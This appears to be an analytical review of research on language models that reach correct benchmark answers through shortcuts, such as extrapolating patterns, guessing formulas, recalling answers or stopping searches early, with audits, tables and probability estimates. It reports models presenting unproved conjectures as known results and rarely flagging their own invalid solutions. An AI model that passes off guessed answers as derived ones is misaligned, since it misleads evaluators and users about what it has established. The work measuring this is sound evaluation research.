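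Another approach is to choose problems where the obvious guess is wrong. *Challenging the Boundaries of Reasoning* (2025), which introduced the olympiad-level test OlymMATH, describes an optimisation problem on which a model answered 3081 by treating the best solution as symmetric. The correct value is 2625. The problem-setter only has to try the tempting guesses before accepting a problem, and doesn't need a larger set of possible answers.

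### FrontierMath's 1% rule

*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) describes its problems as "guessproof": the answers are large numbers or complex mathematical objects, and a solver who hasn't done the mathematical work should have less than a 1% chance of guessing correctly. Reviewers check each problem for this property. They also check that shortcuts and pattern matching generally can't replace real understanding, but the announcement gives no figure for how often a shortcut may succeed.

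Even with this limit, a weak model's correct answers are more likely to be lucky guesses than a strong model's. When Epoch AI announced the test, no model solved more than 2% of the problems. If every problem had been as easy to guess as the limit allows, about half of the correct answers from a model scoring 2% would have been lucky. The actual guess rate is probably far below the limit for most problems, since a large integer or a matrix is much harder to guess than one option in a hundred.

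The rule is also hard to apply because nobody observes the probability it refers to. An author can start by listing what a solver could see without doing the work, such as the answer's sign, parity, rough bounds and any symmetry, and then count the remaining candidates. The problem fails if there are fewer than 100, and having more than 100 is enough only if no candidate stands out. A reviewer who hasn't seen the solution can then write down a few guesses. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026), for which 49 mathematicians compiled 100 research-level questions, used a similar test. Under its guidelines, a reader who makes several guesses without working out any details should have no realistic chance of being right. This is stricter than the 1% rule, under which five guesses could succeed up to 5% of the time.

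Stump and colleagues admit that their contributors sometimes found this hard, because several questions turned out to have very few possible answers. *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (2025) requires answers that a solver can't guess, but notes that researchers can judge this differently, and therefore supplies metadata for each problem. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) includes a rubric that rates how easily guessing can pass a test, from 0 to 3. The rubric counts both uninformed guesses and "semi-informed" ones based on surface features, but it treats success rates below 10% as a minimal problem, a threshold ten times higher than FrontierMath's.

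A reviewer testing the limit directly would need about 300 independent guesses, all wrong, to be fairly confident that the true rate is below 1%. If the rate were 1%, that would happen only about 5% of the time. A language model can easily supply 300 answers without writing out any working. If some are correct, the model may have remembered the answer or worked part of it out, so the result is better evidence about that model than about blind guessing.

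In Mang and colleagues' experiment, the model's leading candidates included the correct answer about as often on OlympiadBench, where answers include formulas, tuples and functions, as on AIME, where the answer is one of a thousand integers. They argue that a model that was guessing would have done much worse on OlympiadBench, and they suspect that memory explains a good part of the result. A wide range of possible answers makes guessing harder, but it doesn't stop a model from recalling an answer it has seen.

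The form of the answer may still affect how often models take shortcuts. Ren and colleagues flagged 16% of solutions to PHYBench, a set of physics problems, for bypassing the intended skill, compared with 42% for the mathematics problems in Humanity's Last Exam, even though PHYBench is among the hardest sets they used. They suggest that integers and named objects may be easier to search for and check than formulas, but they do not claim to have established this as the cause.

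Making the answer larger doesn't stop a solver who can compute it without a valid argument. The numbers of domino coverings for boards of width 2 and lengths 1 to 5 are 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8. From the third onwards, each number is the sum of the previous two. A solver who notices this and assumes the pattern continues will get 1,346,269 for length 30 without explaining why the rule holds. For length 300 the answer has 63 digits, but the same solver needs only 270 more additions, which a short program can do almost instantly.

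## Shortcuts that reach the answer without a valid argument

The solver who extends the domino sequence to length 300 uses a procedure that reliably produces the right 63-digit number, so this isn't guessing in the ordinary sense. The solution lacks only a reason for the rule. Ren and colleagues read solutions by leading models and sorted the shortcuts into five kinds: numerical search, enumeration, pattern guessing, formula guessing and answer guessing. A sixth category holds the rest, such as silently dropping a condition and solving the easier problem that remains.

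### Five routes to the answer

Numerical search means finding a value by repeated calculation when the problem expects a derivation. Suppose a problem asks for the exact root of x⁴ − 10x² + 1 = 0 between 3 and 4, expecting the solver to treat it as a quadratic in x². The solver can instead repeatedly halve the interval containing the root until it has 3.14626, notice that √2 + √3 starts with the same digits, and give that as the answer. The answer is correct, but matching digits don't prove it. For example, π⁴ + π⁵ and e⁶ agree to seven significant figures but aren't equal. The solver could complete the argument by substituting √2 + √3 into the equation. If the grader accepts any number within 5%, the solver doesn't need to find the exact form.

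Enumeration can fail when the solver stops before covering every case. For how many positive integers n is 2ⁿ − 7 a perfect square? A search up to n = 10 finds only n = 3, 4, 5 and 7, giving a count of four, which is wrong. A search up to n = 20 also finds n = 15, since 2¹⁵ − 7 = 181², and gives the correct count of five. Searching up to 1,000 finds no more, but doesn't rule out solutions at larger n. Srinivasa Ramanujan conjectured in 1913 that there were no others, and Trygve Nagell proved it in 1948. Enumeration is a valid method if the solver first shows that no solution lies outside the range searched. The output of one model that Ren and colleagues audited includes an open admission that this step was missing: "I will bet on a small solution I missed".

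In pattern guessing, the solver works out a few cases and assumes that the rest follow the same rule. Ren and colleagues describe a model that had to find a formula for a sequence beginning 1, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9. The sequence resembled a Beatty sequence, which consists of the multiples of a fixed number, each rounded down, so the model used the tenth term, 16, to estimate that number as about 1.6. It settled on the golden ratio, 1.618…, because that fitted. However, a multiplier of 1.62 gives the same first 20 terms and differs only at the 21st. The guess was a good one, because the golden ratio is a much more natural constant for a sequence defined in terms of itself, but the listed terms didn't establish it.

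Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* describes a similar case involving a Google model from 2025. The problem, about a way of sorting permutations, needs a formula that a mathematician published in 2020. The model sometimes recalled the formula. When it tried to derive the formula, it succeeded only by calculating values for small n and extrapolating. Epoch AI designs FrontierMath problems to resist this strategy, but notes that models can be quite good at it.

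Formula guessing starts from the form of the answer and then fits or checks the constants. A problem in Ren and colleagues' study asks for the greatest length of a closed tour through 1,038 equally spaced points on a circle. The model wrote that for n = 2m points the maximum "is known to be" 2m² − 2m + 2, checked this for n = 4, 6 and 8, and substituted m = 519 to get 537,686. A quadratic has three constants, so some quadratic passes through any three values. The checks therefore support the formula only if the model recalled it beforehand rather than choosing the constants to fit those three cases, and a reader can't tell from the solution which happened.

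In physics, the guessed formula is often a remembered one. Another problem is to find the shape of a hanging elastic rope whose natural length is zero. When the model got stuck, it gave a parabola from memory and added a two-line justification. Ren and colleagues object that it never derived the shape from the law of elasticity. But that derivation is short. Let s be the fraction of the rope's mass on one side of a point with coordinates (x, y). With zero natural length, the horizontal and vertical parts of the tension are proportional to dx/ds and dy/ds. Gravity pulls equally on equal masses, so d²x/ds² is zero and d²y/ds² is constant. Then x is linear in s and y is quadratic, so the curve is a parabola. A two-line justification could therefore be valid, depending on its content.

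Finally, answer guessing means proposing a candidate and checking only that it is consistent with the given facts. One model was asked to identify a thallium salt that is 81% metal by mass. It recalled thallium sulfate, confirmed that it is 81% thallium, and stopped without calculating the percentages for thallium carbonate (87%) or thallium nitrate (77%). Even checking those two might not have been enough, because thallium formate is 82% thallium. Ren and colleagues contrast this with a solution about another metal salt, which first used the data to derive an equation relating the mass of the metal to the mass of the rest of the compound. It then tried iron, checked every condition, and used the equation to exclude the alternatives.

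A model can also reproduce an answer from its training data and give an unrelated argument for it. In a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a snail must cross a board of 2,024 rows and 2,023 columns that contains hidden monsters, and solvers must find the smallest number of attempts that guarantees success. The answer is 3, which seems implausibly low. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think gave this answer in four of its ten tries, each time with a strategy that fails if the monsters lie along a diagonal, and answered 2,022 in another four. The problem was public before the model's training data ended, so the 3 probably came from that data.

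The mix of shortcuts differs by subject. The table gives the share of each kind among the solutions that Ren and colleagues' model judges flagged.

| Subject | Numerical search | Enumeration | Pattern guessing | Formula guessing | Answer guessing | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 9.1% | 7.2% | 8.4% | 44.0% | 24.7% | 6.7% |
| Physics | 1.4% | 0.7% | 2.2% | 65.5% | 11.5% | 18.7% |
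| Chemistry | 1.4% | 4.3% | 0.7% | 18.8% | 60.1% | 14.5% |

Ren and colleagues suggest that searching is mostly confined to mathematics because it needs a target that is easy to check. The individual percentages are rough. When an earlier version of the judge and a human expert both flagged a solution, they agreed on the kind of shortcut only 48% of the time. The categories also overlap. For example, the formula for the circular tour could have been a recalled result or a pattern drawn from three cases.

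### Six consecutive primes

The search for six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product, which Ren and colleagues count as a hack, was very short. The sixth root of the product is about 200,162.3, and the model tested the 35 odd numbers between 200,130 and 200,200. Seven of these are prime: 200,131, 200,153, 200,159, 200,171, 200,177, 200,183 and 200,191. They contain only two runs of six consecutive primes, with averages of 200,162.3 and 200,172.3. The first average is close to the sixth root, which suggests the first run is the answer. Multiplying its six primes and comparing the result with the given number shows whether it is correct.

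Because prime factorisation is unique, the match proves the answer as long as the primality tests are sound. Ren and colleagues' remaining objection is that the model bypassed the skill being tested. If the problem was meant to test number theory, the complaint is reasonable, since the model did hardly any. Still, it is hard to see a better derivation, because any solver has to estimate the size of the primes and then find out which nearby numbers are prime. Ren and colleagues allow candidate testing where it is the accepted method and the check is conclusive, and one of their instructions for discouraging shortcuts permits a systematic search if no analytic method exists. This solution may well be a poor demonstration of skill, but counting it as a hack overstates how often models give answers they haven't established.

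### Answers that certify themselves

The six primes are a self-certifying answer, meaning one that anybody can confirm from the problem statement alone. Other examples are a factor of a large number, a route through a maze, and a labelling of a cube's edges that gives every face the same sum. These problems ask for an object with some property, and a single object that has the property is a complete answer, whether the solver derived it, searched for it or guessed it.

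"Find all" problems, like the functional equation from the 2002 olympiad, are different because the answer includes a claim that nothing else has the property. The answer to a "how many" problem depends on the same kind of claim, but less obviously. Anyone can check that 2ⁿ − 7 is a square for n = 3, 4, 5, 7 and 15, but checking those cases can't confirm that there are only five.

"Find the maximum" also combines two claims, that some case reaches the value and that no case exceeds it. A checked example proves only the first. Another 2024 olympiad problem is to find the smallest c such that, for every function f satisfying a certain condition, f(r) + f(−r) takes at most c different values. The correct answer is 2. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think answered 1 in nine of ten tries. In the other, it found a function for which the sum takes two values, which is not easy to find and proves that c is at least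 2. It then made up a related result and said it could only assume that this gave the upper bound. Final-answer grading would give this attempt full marks, even though it proves only the lower bound.

FrontierMath: Open Problems, which Epoch AI launched in July 2026, is a set of unsolved problems. They have no reference answers, so each comes with a program that checks proposed solutions. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, most of the problems ask for a precisely specified object that is infeasible to find by brute force but feasible to check. One of the simpler programs tests whether the proposed integers solve a polynomial equation.

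In this design, the program can confirm that an object has the desired properties, but it can't confirm that no such object exists. Epoch AI estimates that at least 10% and probably less than 40% of the problems have no solution that its programs could accept. The need for a checkable object also favours combinatorics and number theory and excludes many important questions.

Some of the checking programs accept strong numerical evidence instead of proof. For example, factoring certain very large integers within a time limit is thought to require a general mathematical breakthrough. Multiplying the factors confirms each factorisation, but a few successes don't prove that the method will always be that fast. A mathematician also has to confirm a solution before Epoch AI adds it to its headline count.

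### Guessing the best constant in an inequality

An inequality proof normally has no final answer to grade, so Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, rewrote such proofs as two types of short-answer question. In a bound problem, the solver finds the largest or smallest constant that makes an inequality true. In a relation problem, the solver chooses which sign belongs between two expressions, from six options including "none of the above". Their test, IneqMath, has 96 bound problems and 104 relation problems, all written by olympiad-level medallists. Always giving the most common answer would score 18%.

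A solver who tries a few values can do much better than that. One of the bound problems asks for the smallest C such that, for all positive x, y and z with x + y + z = 1,

xy(y + 4z) + yz(z + 4x) + zx(x + 4y) ≤ C.

Setting all three variables to 1/3 gives 5/9, which is the right answer. Contest inequalities are often symmetric, and equality often holds when the variables are equal, so trying this case is a good way to find the constant. But this case shows only that C can't be less than 5/9.

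The rest of the proof takes more thought. Multiplied out, the left-hand side is xy² + yz² + zx² + 12xyz. Replacing x by y, y by z and z by x leaves it unchanged, so we can assume that x is the middle of the three in size. Then

x(y + z)² − (xy² + yz² + zx² + xyz) = z(y − x)(x − z) ≥ 0.

Since y + z = 1 − x, the bracket is at most x(1 − x)², and so at most 4/27. The remaining term, 11xyz, is at most 11/27, because the product of three positive numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal. Adding these bounds gives 15/27, or 5/9.

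The shortcut fails if the term 12xyz is removed. Equal variables then give 1/9, but x = 1/3 and y = 2/3 with z close to 0 gives almost 4/27, the correct constant. A solver who only tries equal variables will get the first problem right and the second wrong, without justifying either answer.

Relation problems can be even easier. One of the training examples has positive a, b and c with abc = 1, and compares

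(b + c)/√a + (c + a)/√b + (a + b)/√c with √a + √b + √c + 3.

If all three variables are 1, both sides equal 6. If they are 4, 1 and 1/4, the left side is 14.875 and the right side is 6.5. These two calculations leave only "≥" and "none of the above" as possible answers, and "≥" is correct.

Sheng and colleagues used four model judges to catch such solutions, in addition to one that checks the answer. The first looks for general conclusions drawn from particular values, the second for logical gaps, the third for improper use of approximations and the fourth for arithmetic errors. A solution has to pass all five judges to count as correct. Grok 3 mini, a model from xAI, scored 71.5% on answers alone and 6.0% when the judges also checked its steps. Sheng and colleagues call this a drop of 65.5%, but it is 65.5 percentage points. About 92% of the model's solutions with correct answers failed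 the check of their steps. The average score over the models tested fell from 43.0% to 5.0%.

These figures probably overstate how many answers lacked a valid argument. The logical-gap judge flags vague or missing steps, which is a stricter test than whether the argument establishes the answer. It failed 85% of solutions on average. The arithmetic judge matched human labels only 71% of the time, but it failed just 7% of solutions, so it can't account for much of the fall.

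The models in the paper date from early 2025 or before, and some newer ones do far better on the IneqMath leaderboard. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 66.5% on answers and 47.0% with the steps judged. But xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, scored 76.0% on answers and only 8.0% with the steps judged, an even larger drop than Grok 3 mini's. Someone who saw only the answer scores would conclude that Grok 4 was better at inequalities than GPT-5. Most of Grok 4's failures were for logical gaps, so it may have written very brief solutions. A judge can't distinguish work that a model left out from work it never did. In February 2026 the leaderboard had no models newer than August 2025, so it doesn't show how current ones compare.

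Researchers can also ask for the proof itself in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step. In 2025, the best specialised prover tested on IneqMath's Lean translation of its problems solved 14.0% of them, with 32 attempts at each. Newer systems such as the one in *IneqAgent* (2026) also write their proofs in Lean, where knowing the best constant doesn't help without an argument for it.

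### What mathematicians saw in o3-mini's working

Ho, Denain and Glazer (2025), in *Beyond benchmark scores*, looked for shortcuts in work on research-level problems. They asked fourteen mathematicians to read 29 attempts at FrontierMath by o3-mini-high, which is OpenAI's January 2025 model o3-mini set to its highest level of effort. Thirteen of the attempts had ended in the correct answer. The mathematicians read the raw reasoning traces, the text the model produced while working on each problem.

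The reviewers agreed that the model was extremely knowledgeable. In about two thirds of the traces, they gave it at least 3 out of 5 for bringing in relevant results. They were less impressed by its precision, and one called it a "vibes-based inductive reasoner" that tries quick experiments to get a feel for a problem. In one case the model made a correct conjecture, didn't try to prove it, and used it to get the right answer. Ho and colleagues call this "cheesing". The reviewers found some cheesing in a substantial minority of the 13 correct traces.

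In other cases, the model's reasoning was nearly correct but it didn't reach the right answer. On a problem about partitions, it did almost everything right but failed to add up its results at the end, so it got no credit. The problem's author was very impressed with the attempt.

Thirteen correct traces are too few to estimate a rate, and OpenAI had chosen which traces to share. The traces were also working notes, and a mathematician's rough work contains many unproved conjectures too. FrontierMath requires only an answer, so the model had little reason to prove its conjectures.

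The FrontierMath team had noticed this possibility when it released the test in 2024. Live Science's *Mathematicians devised novel problems to challenge advanced AIs' reasoning skills* quotes the team as writing that on one problem "running a few simple simulations was sufficient to make accurate guesses". For example, suppose the answer is an expected value of 7, and single runs of the simulation have a standard deviation of 5. The average of 10,000 runs then has a standard error of 0.05. A solver who gets 7.03 and has reason to expect a whole number can be practically certain of the answer without knowing how to derive it.

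The authors added that the models' low scores showed that such guessing fails on the vast majority of the problems. This is right for the models of 2024, because none of them scored more than 2%, and accuracy can't be lower than the lucky rate if the grader accepts every valid solution. But later models score much higher and can run larger experiments, so the argument doesn't give such a low limit for them and, like the study of o3-mini, is now mainly of historical interest.

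### When guessing from cases is good evidence

Mathematicians work this way too. They calculate examples, notice a pattern, and often believe it long before anyone has a proof, as Ramanujan did 35 years before Nagell found one. Dan Romik, a mathematician who tested Gemini 2.5 Deep Think for Epoch AI, gave it a hard problem of his own. The model identified the relevant known techniques and applied them heuristically to get the right answer. Much human work in mathematics looks like this before someone writes it up.

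The reply defends the answers well, at least in some cases. A pattern is much better supported if it correctly predicts cases that the solver didn't use to find it. In the domino problem, suppose the solver assumes that each number is a fixed combination of the previous two. The values 1, 2, 3 and 5 determine both coefficients, so 8 is the first real test. If the rule also gives the next ten values, a failure at the eleventh would be surprising.

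A reason to expect a certain kind of formula helps even more, and can turn the pattern into a proof. The sum of the first n cubes must be a polynomial of degree 4 in n, because increasing n by one adds a cube. Two such polynomials that agree at five points are identical. Checking the formula n²(n + 1)²/4 for n = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 therefore proves it for every n.

Without such a reason, a pattern can hold in an enormous number of cases and still be false. In 1919 George Pólya conjectured that, for every n ≥ 2, at least half of the positive integers up to n have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. This is true for every n up to 906,150,256 and false for the next. Small cases are also weak evidence if they are all of one type, like the cases with equal variables that give the wrong constant once 12xyz is removed.

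However, strong evidence that an answer is true is not evidence that the solver can prove it. One of the mathematicians who read o3-mini's traces said it fell well short of a human mathematician because it didn't try to prove what it discovered. Mathematicians also usually say which of their claims are conjectures. If a solver writes "I checked this up to n = 20 and assume it continues", readers can decide how far to trust the solution. The model that called its formula for the circular tour "known" after checking three cases gave readers much less information for judging it.

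## How often correct answers come with invalid solutions

Scores alone can't show how often correct answers come with invalid solutions, so somebody has to read the solutions. Four research groups did this for hard problems between April 2025 and September 2026. The share of correct answers with valid solutions ranged from zero for one model to about 99%. Part of the difference is real, because the groups tested different models on different problems, and part comes from what each group counted as a flaw.

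### Contest problems in 2025

Mahdavi and colleagues took 455 problems from the shortlists for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) from 2009 to 2023. Each model probably attempted only some of them, since DeepSeek R1 solved 3.8% of its problems and no whole number out of 455 rounds to that percentage. The evaluators counted a solution as correct only if it addressed every part of the problem and contained no significant errors. A solution that included only some of the essential steps was at best partially correct. The table shows the results for problems that have a final answer.

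| Model | Final answer correct | Correct solutions among these | Smallest counts that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 63.2% | 0% | 0 of 12 |
| o3-mini | 48.3% | 14.3% | 2 of 14 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 43.8% | 0% | 0 of 7 |
| o1-mini | 35.0% | 0% | 0 of 7 |
| o1 | 30.8% | 12.5% | 1 of 8 |

The paper gives only percentages, so the real counts could be multiples of those in the last column. If the counts are as shown, the study is too small to compare the models. Even if a fifth of o1-mini's correct answers normally came with a correct solution, there would still be a 21% chance that none of its seven correct answers did. But three correct solutions among 48 correct answers are enough to show that valid solutions were rare.

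Models often got the right answer without a correct solution. On these counts, o3-mini did so in 12 of the 27 attempts that lacked a correct solution, so g was 0.44. It was 0.63 for DeepSeek R1 and 0.28 for o1. One shortlist problem is to find how many knights can stand in a labyrinth of n straight walls, with a door at each crossing, so that no two can ever meet. A model counted 2, 3 and 4 knights for one, two and three walls and concluded that the answer is always n + 1. That is correct, but the model gave no argument for larger n. Mahdavi and colleagues found that generalising from examples and trial and error were both more common on problems that required a final answer than on those that required only a proof.

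In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) collected human verdicts on 5,062 proofs by language models. The 13 judges had taken part in the IMO or reached the last stages of selection for it, and their guidelines set out which omissions a correct proof could contain. For 112 of the problems, which came from four 2025 contests that mark only the answer, the researchers kept only solutions with the right answer, and the judges decided whether each was also a correct proof.

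Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 had similar final-answer accuracy. When a correct proof was also required, Gemini's accuracy fell by 8% and o3's by almost 30%. Dekoninck and colleagues also report that 59.5% of o3's answers contained a correct proof. They don't say whether these percentages are shares of all the problems or of the correct answers. Depending on the reading, between 30% and 40% of o3's correct answers lacked a valid proof.

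The true figures for single attempts may be a little lower, because when a model's answer was wrong, the researchers ran it again until it got one right. This gives extra weight to problems the model usually gets wrong, where a correct answer is more likely to be lucky.

Even so, these results are far better than those on the IMO shortlist, mainly because the problems were easier to prove. On shortlist problems elsewhere in the corpus, the best model's proofs were correct only 18% of the time. Among the 112 contest problems, invalid proofs were also more common on harder problems, and they were most common in geometry.

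Readers can't rely on models to flag their invalid solutions. Among more than 1,700 incorrect solutions across the corpus, Dekoninck and colleagues found only 114 with a statement that the model couldn't solve the problem, and 109 of those were from o3.

### An audit of eleven newer models

The models in both of these studies are now old. In August 2026, Ren and colleagues published an audit of 3,528 solutions by eleven newer models to problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They wanted to know how many of the solutions used a shortcut that avoided the skill being tested. They prompted the models for step-by-step solutions with full reasoning and didn't mention shortcuts.

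Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 decided by majority vote whether each solution was valid. They saw the problem and the solution but not the reference answer, so they couldn't approve a solution just because its final answer matched. No model judged its own work, so when one of the three had written the solution, the panel flagged it only if both of the others found it invalid.

To calibrate the panel, 21 experts with PhDs in the three subjects labelled 300 solutions, with one expert per solution. The researchers used 180 of the labels to refine the judges' instructions and kept the other 120 for a final test. The panel agreed with the experts on 75% of those 120.

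Ren and colleagues call all their rates lower bounds because, in the 300 solutions that experts checked, the panel missed more shortcuts than it wrongly flagged. However, they had deliberately chosen those solutions to include many likely shortcuts. Where shortcuts are rarer, the panel has fewer to miss and more sound solutions to flag by mistake, so its rates could be too high.

The panel flagged 2.2% of solutions to textbook problems, 28.3% of solutions to contest problems and 37.4% of solutions to problems from Humanity's Last Exam. These rates include solutions with wrong answers, so they aren't the share of correct answers that came from shortcuts. The models got 89.1% of the textbook problems right, so even if every flagged solution to those problems had a correct answer, only 2.5% of the correct answers would have come from shortcuts. This calculation doesn't give a similarly useful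 limit for the harder problems, because many of the flagged solutions had wrong answers.

The higher rates also partly reflect weak or outdated models. Among solutions from the strongest current version in each model family, the panel flagged 16.1% for contest problems and 26.3% for Humanity's Last Exam. The low rate on PHYBench (16%) and the high rate on the mathematics in Humanity's Last Exam (42%) suggest that something besides difficulty also affects the rate.

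The next table has the figures needed to estimate g. The paper's main text describes these results as covering only the hardest tier, but according to the appendix, they pool the contest problems with Humanity's Last Exam. The appendix must be right, because the two tiers together make up the 3,528 solutions. The last column is calculated from the second and third.

| Model | Correct | Correct without a shortcut | Flagged share of correct answers | Estimated g |
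|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 38.0% | 21.0% | 0.16 |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9% | 41.7% | 11.0% | 0.09 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.7% | 34.8% | 23.9% | 0.17 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 45.6% | 37.5% | 17.8% | 0.13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 40.4% | 8.2% | 0.06 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 33.1% | 21.2% | 0.13 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37.4% | 30.1% | 19.5% | 0.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 26.0% | 23.7% | 0.11 |
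| GPT-5.2 | 19.6% | 15.8% | 19.0% | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.5% | 11.0% | 28.8% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 5.7% | 44.1% | 0.05 |

Depending on the model, between 8.2% and 44.1% of correct answers came from flagged solutions. Ren and colleagues write that this share grows steeply as models get weaker, but the trend depends mostly on the two weakest models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4.1, and there is hardly any trend among the other nine. For example, GPT-5.5 gets more than twice as many problems right as GPT-5.2, but the panel flagged the solutions behind about a fifth of the correct answers from each.

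### Stronger models are lucky more often

In the estimates of g, the valid share, v, is the share of attempts that were correct without a shortcut. For GPT-5.5, v is 0.380, so 62.0% of its attempts lacked a valid solution. This includes the 10.1% of attempts that were correct but flagged, so g is 10.1/62.0, or 0.16. For GPT-4.1, g is 4.4/94.3, or 0.05. When it lacks a valid solution, GPT-5.5, the stronger model, is therefore more than three times as likely as GPT-4.1 to get the right answer.

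We can also use the table to separate how often a model takes shortcuts from how often they work. The panel flagged 60.4% of GPT-4.1's solutions for taking shortcuts, which is 64% of its invalid attempts, but only 7% of the flagged solutions had the right answer. GPT-5.5 took a shortcut in only 35% of its invalid attempts, but 46% of its shortcuts reached the right answer. Presumably a model that knows more is also better at guessing what a formula should look like.

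A correct answer from GPT-4.1 therefore has a higher likelihood ratio, about 21, compared with 6 for GPT-5.5. But GPT-4.1 rarely produces a valid solution, so the odds of one are much lower to begin with. They rise from 0.057:0.943 to about 1.3:1 after a correct answer, a probability of 0.56. For GPT-5.5, they rise from 0.38:0.62 to about 3.8:1, a probability of 0.79. A correct answer from GPT-5.5 is still more likely to come with a valid solution, even though it raises the odds by a smaller factor.

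These estimates rest on some questionable assumptions:

- Every flagged solution is invalid. This is false for at least one, the search for six consecutive primes, which proves its answer.
- Every unflagged solution with a correct answer is valid. But the panel looked for shortcuts and not for errors, and it also missed many shortcuts.
- Every valid solution gets its mark. The experts found that about 3% of the problems they sampled were defective, some with wrong reference answers.

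The first two assumptions matter most. If a quarter of GPT-5.5's flagged correct solutions actually establish their answers, its g falls to 0.13. If instead one in ten of its unflagged correct solutions is invalid, g rises to 0.21. The contrast with GPT-4.1 remains in either case, but the second decimal place of these estimates is not reliable.

A strong model doesn't necessarily have a high lucky rate. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored almost as well as GPT-5.5, but its estimated g was only 0.06. It took shortcuts less often, and only about a quarter of them succeeded.

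For several of the stronger models, a correct answer was almost no evidence against a shortcut. The panel flagged shortcuts in 22.0% of all GPT-5.5's solutions and in 21.0% of those with correct answers. For Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3.7-Max, flagged solutions were slightly more likely to have correct answers than unflagged ones. A correct answer is still some evidence that a solution is valid, because many unflagged solutions contain ordinary mistakes that lead to wrong answers. But it can't rule out a shortcut that reaches the correct answer as often as a derivation does.

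### How the ranking changes

GPT-5.5 has the highest accuracy in the table, but it falls to third if flagged answers lose credit. Kimi-K3 (41.7%) then ranks first, and Gemini 3.1 Pro (40.4%) rises from fifth to second. DeepSeek-V4-Pro drops from third to fifth, and the order of the lower half doesn't change.

The new ranking of the top four models is not very certain. Their scores are within 4.2 percentage points of each other, and each score, based on about 320 solutions, has a margin of error of roughly five points either way. Because the models worked on mostly the same problems, the comparison between them is somewhat more precise than these margins suggest, but probably not precise enough to determine which is first.

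Missing responses could also affect the scores. Kimi-K3 gave no response to 7.2% of the problems, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 22.7%, because their reasoning became extremely long. The total number of solutions suggests that Ren and colleagues left these problems out of the averages. If they did, counting the missing responses as failures would lower Kimi-K3's score without shortcuts to 38.7%, behind Gemini's, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's to 26.9%.

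Gemini also benefits from the rule about models judging their own work, as do Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, because flagging one of their solutions takes two votes out of two instead of two out of three. However, in a separate comparison, a single judge from another company flagged 13.4% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's solutions, close to the panel's 14.1%. The rule therefore probably isn't the main reason for Gemini's low rate, unless that judge was lenient.

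Ren and colleagues ran this comparison to see how shortcuts changed between model versions. They used one outside judge for each model family, so the rates can be compared only within a family. The share of flagged solutions fell from 49.5% to 37.0% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, and from 20.7% to 13.4% between Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro. For Claude Opus, it fell from 50.3% in version 4.5 to 20.4% in version 4.7, then rose to 35.2% in version 4.8.

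A model can take more shortcuts without getting more lucky answers. In the main audit, Claude Opus 4.8 took a shortcut in 52% of its invalid attempts, up from 31% for Opus 4.7. But its shortcuts worked only half as often, so its estimated g was slightly lower.

### Physics solutions with mostly harmless errors

The September 2026 study by Yeadon and colleagues seems to show that correct answers are much more trustworthy. Its 237 solutions came from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 154 with the right answer, 24 (16%) contained a false step, but most of the false steps made no difference to the argument.

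The researchers sorted the 24 solutions by the part that the error played:

| Role of the error | Solutions |
|---|---|
| In an approach the model abandoned, or repaired before the conclusion | 8 |
| In an additional claim that the answer didn't need | 7 |
| A numerical or algebraic mistake too small or too well placed to change the answer | 7 |
| In the argument that was supposed to support the answer | 2 |

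According to Yeadon and colleagues, only the last two solutions reached the right answer without a valid argument for it. One question was which parameters of a violin model change when a mute is put on the bridge, and whether the last of them goes up or down. The solution gave the answer "down" because the amplitude of a vibration decreases. But the last parameter was the frequency of a resonance, which also decreases because the mute adds mass.

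The other question asked how many eigenvalues of a certain kind lie below 14 in a physical theory with extra dimensions. The model claimed that every eigenvalue except zero occurs exactly twice, and used this to count zero and two others. The two others are actually different numbers, about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so the count of three was correct. An invalid solution could easily get either question right, because one answer was a choice between two directions and the other was a small whole number that doesn't depend on the exact eigenvalues.

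On that count, two of the 154 correct answers (1.3%) lacked a valid solution. In all, 85 of the 237 attempts lacked one, so g was about 0.02 (2/85). The count of two may be too low, because some or all of the seven numerical and algebraic mistakes could make the argument depend on a false value. If they all did, 9 of the 154 correct answers (5.8%) would lack a valid solution, and g would be about 0.10.

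### Why the two 2026 studies differ

The most important difference is the subject. Ren and colleagues report figures by subject for the three models on their panel, two of which Yeadon and colleagues also tested. Across all subjects, 16% of these models' correct answers came from flagged solutions. The share was 21% in mathematics, 16% in chemistry and only 5% in physics. The models took shortcuts in about 10% of their physics solutions, but these often involved asserting a formula that turned out to be wrong.

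The physics percentages fit 5 flagged solutions among 97 correct ones, which isn't much of a disagreement with 2 among 154. If the true rates were equal, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 11% of the time, even before accounting for several solutions answering the same question. Limiting the comparison to physics therefore removes most of the apparent gap between the studies.

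Although these numbers are similar, the studies use different definitions. Yeadon and colleagues let unsupported but plausible claims pass, while Ren and colleagues flag a formula that the solver asserts instead of deriving. A solution that recalls the right formula and applies it correctly could therefore pass in Yeadon's study and fail in Ren's. Conversely, a false remark in an abandoned approach counts as an error for Yeadon and colleagues but not as a shortcut for Ren and colleagues.

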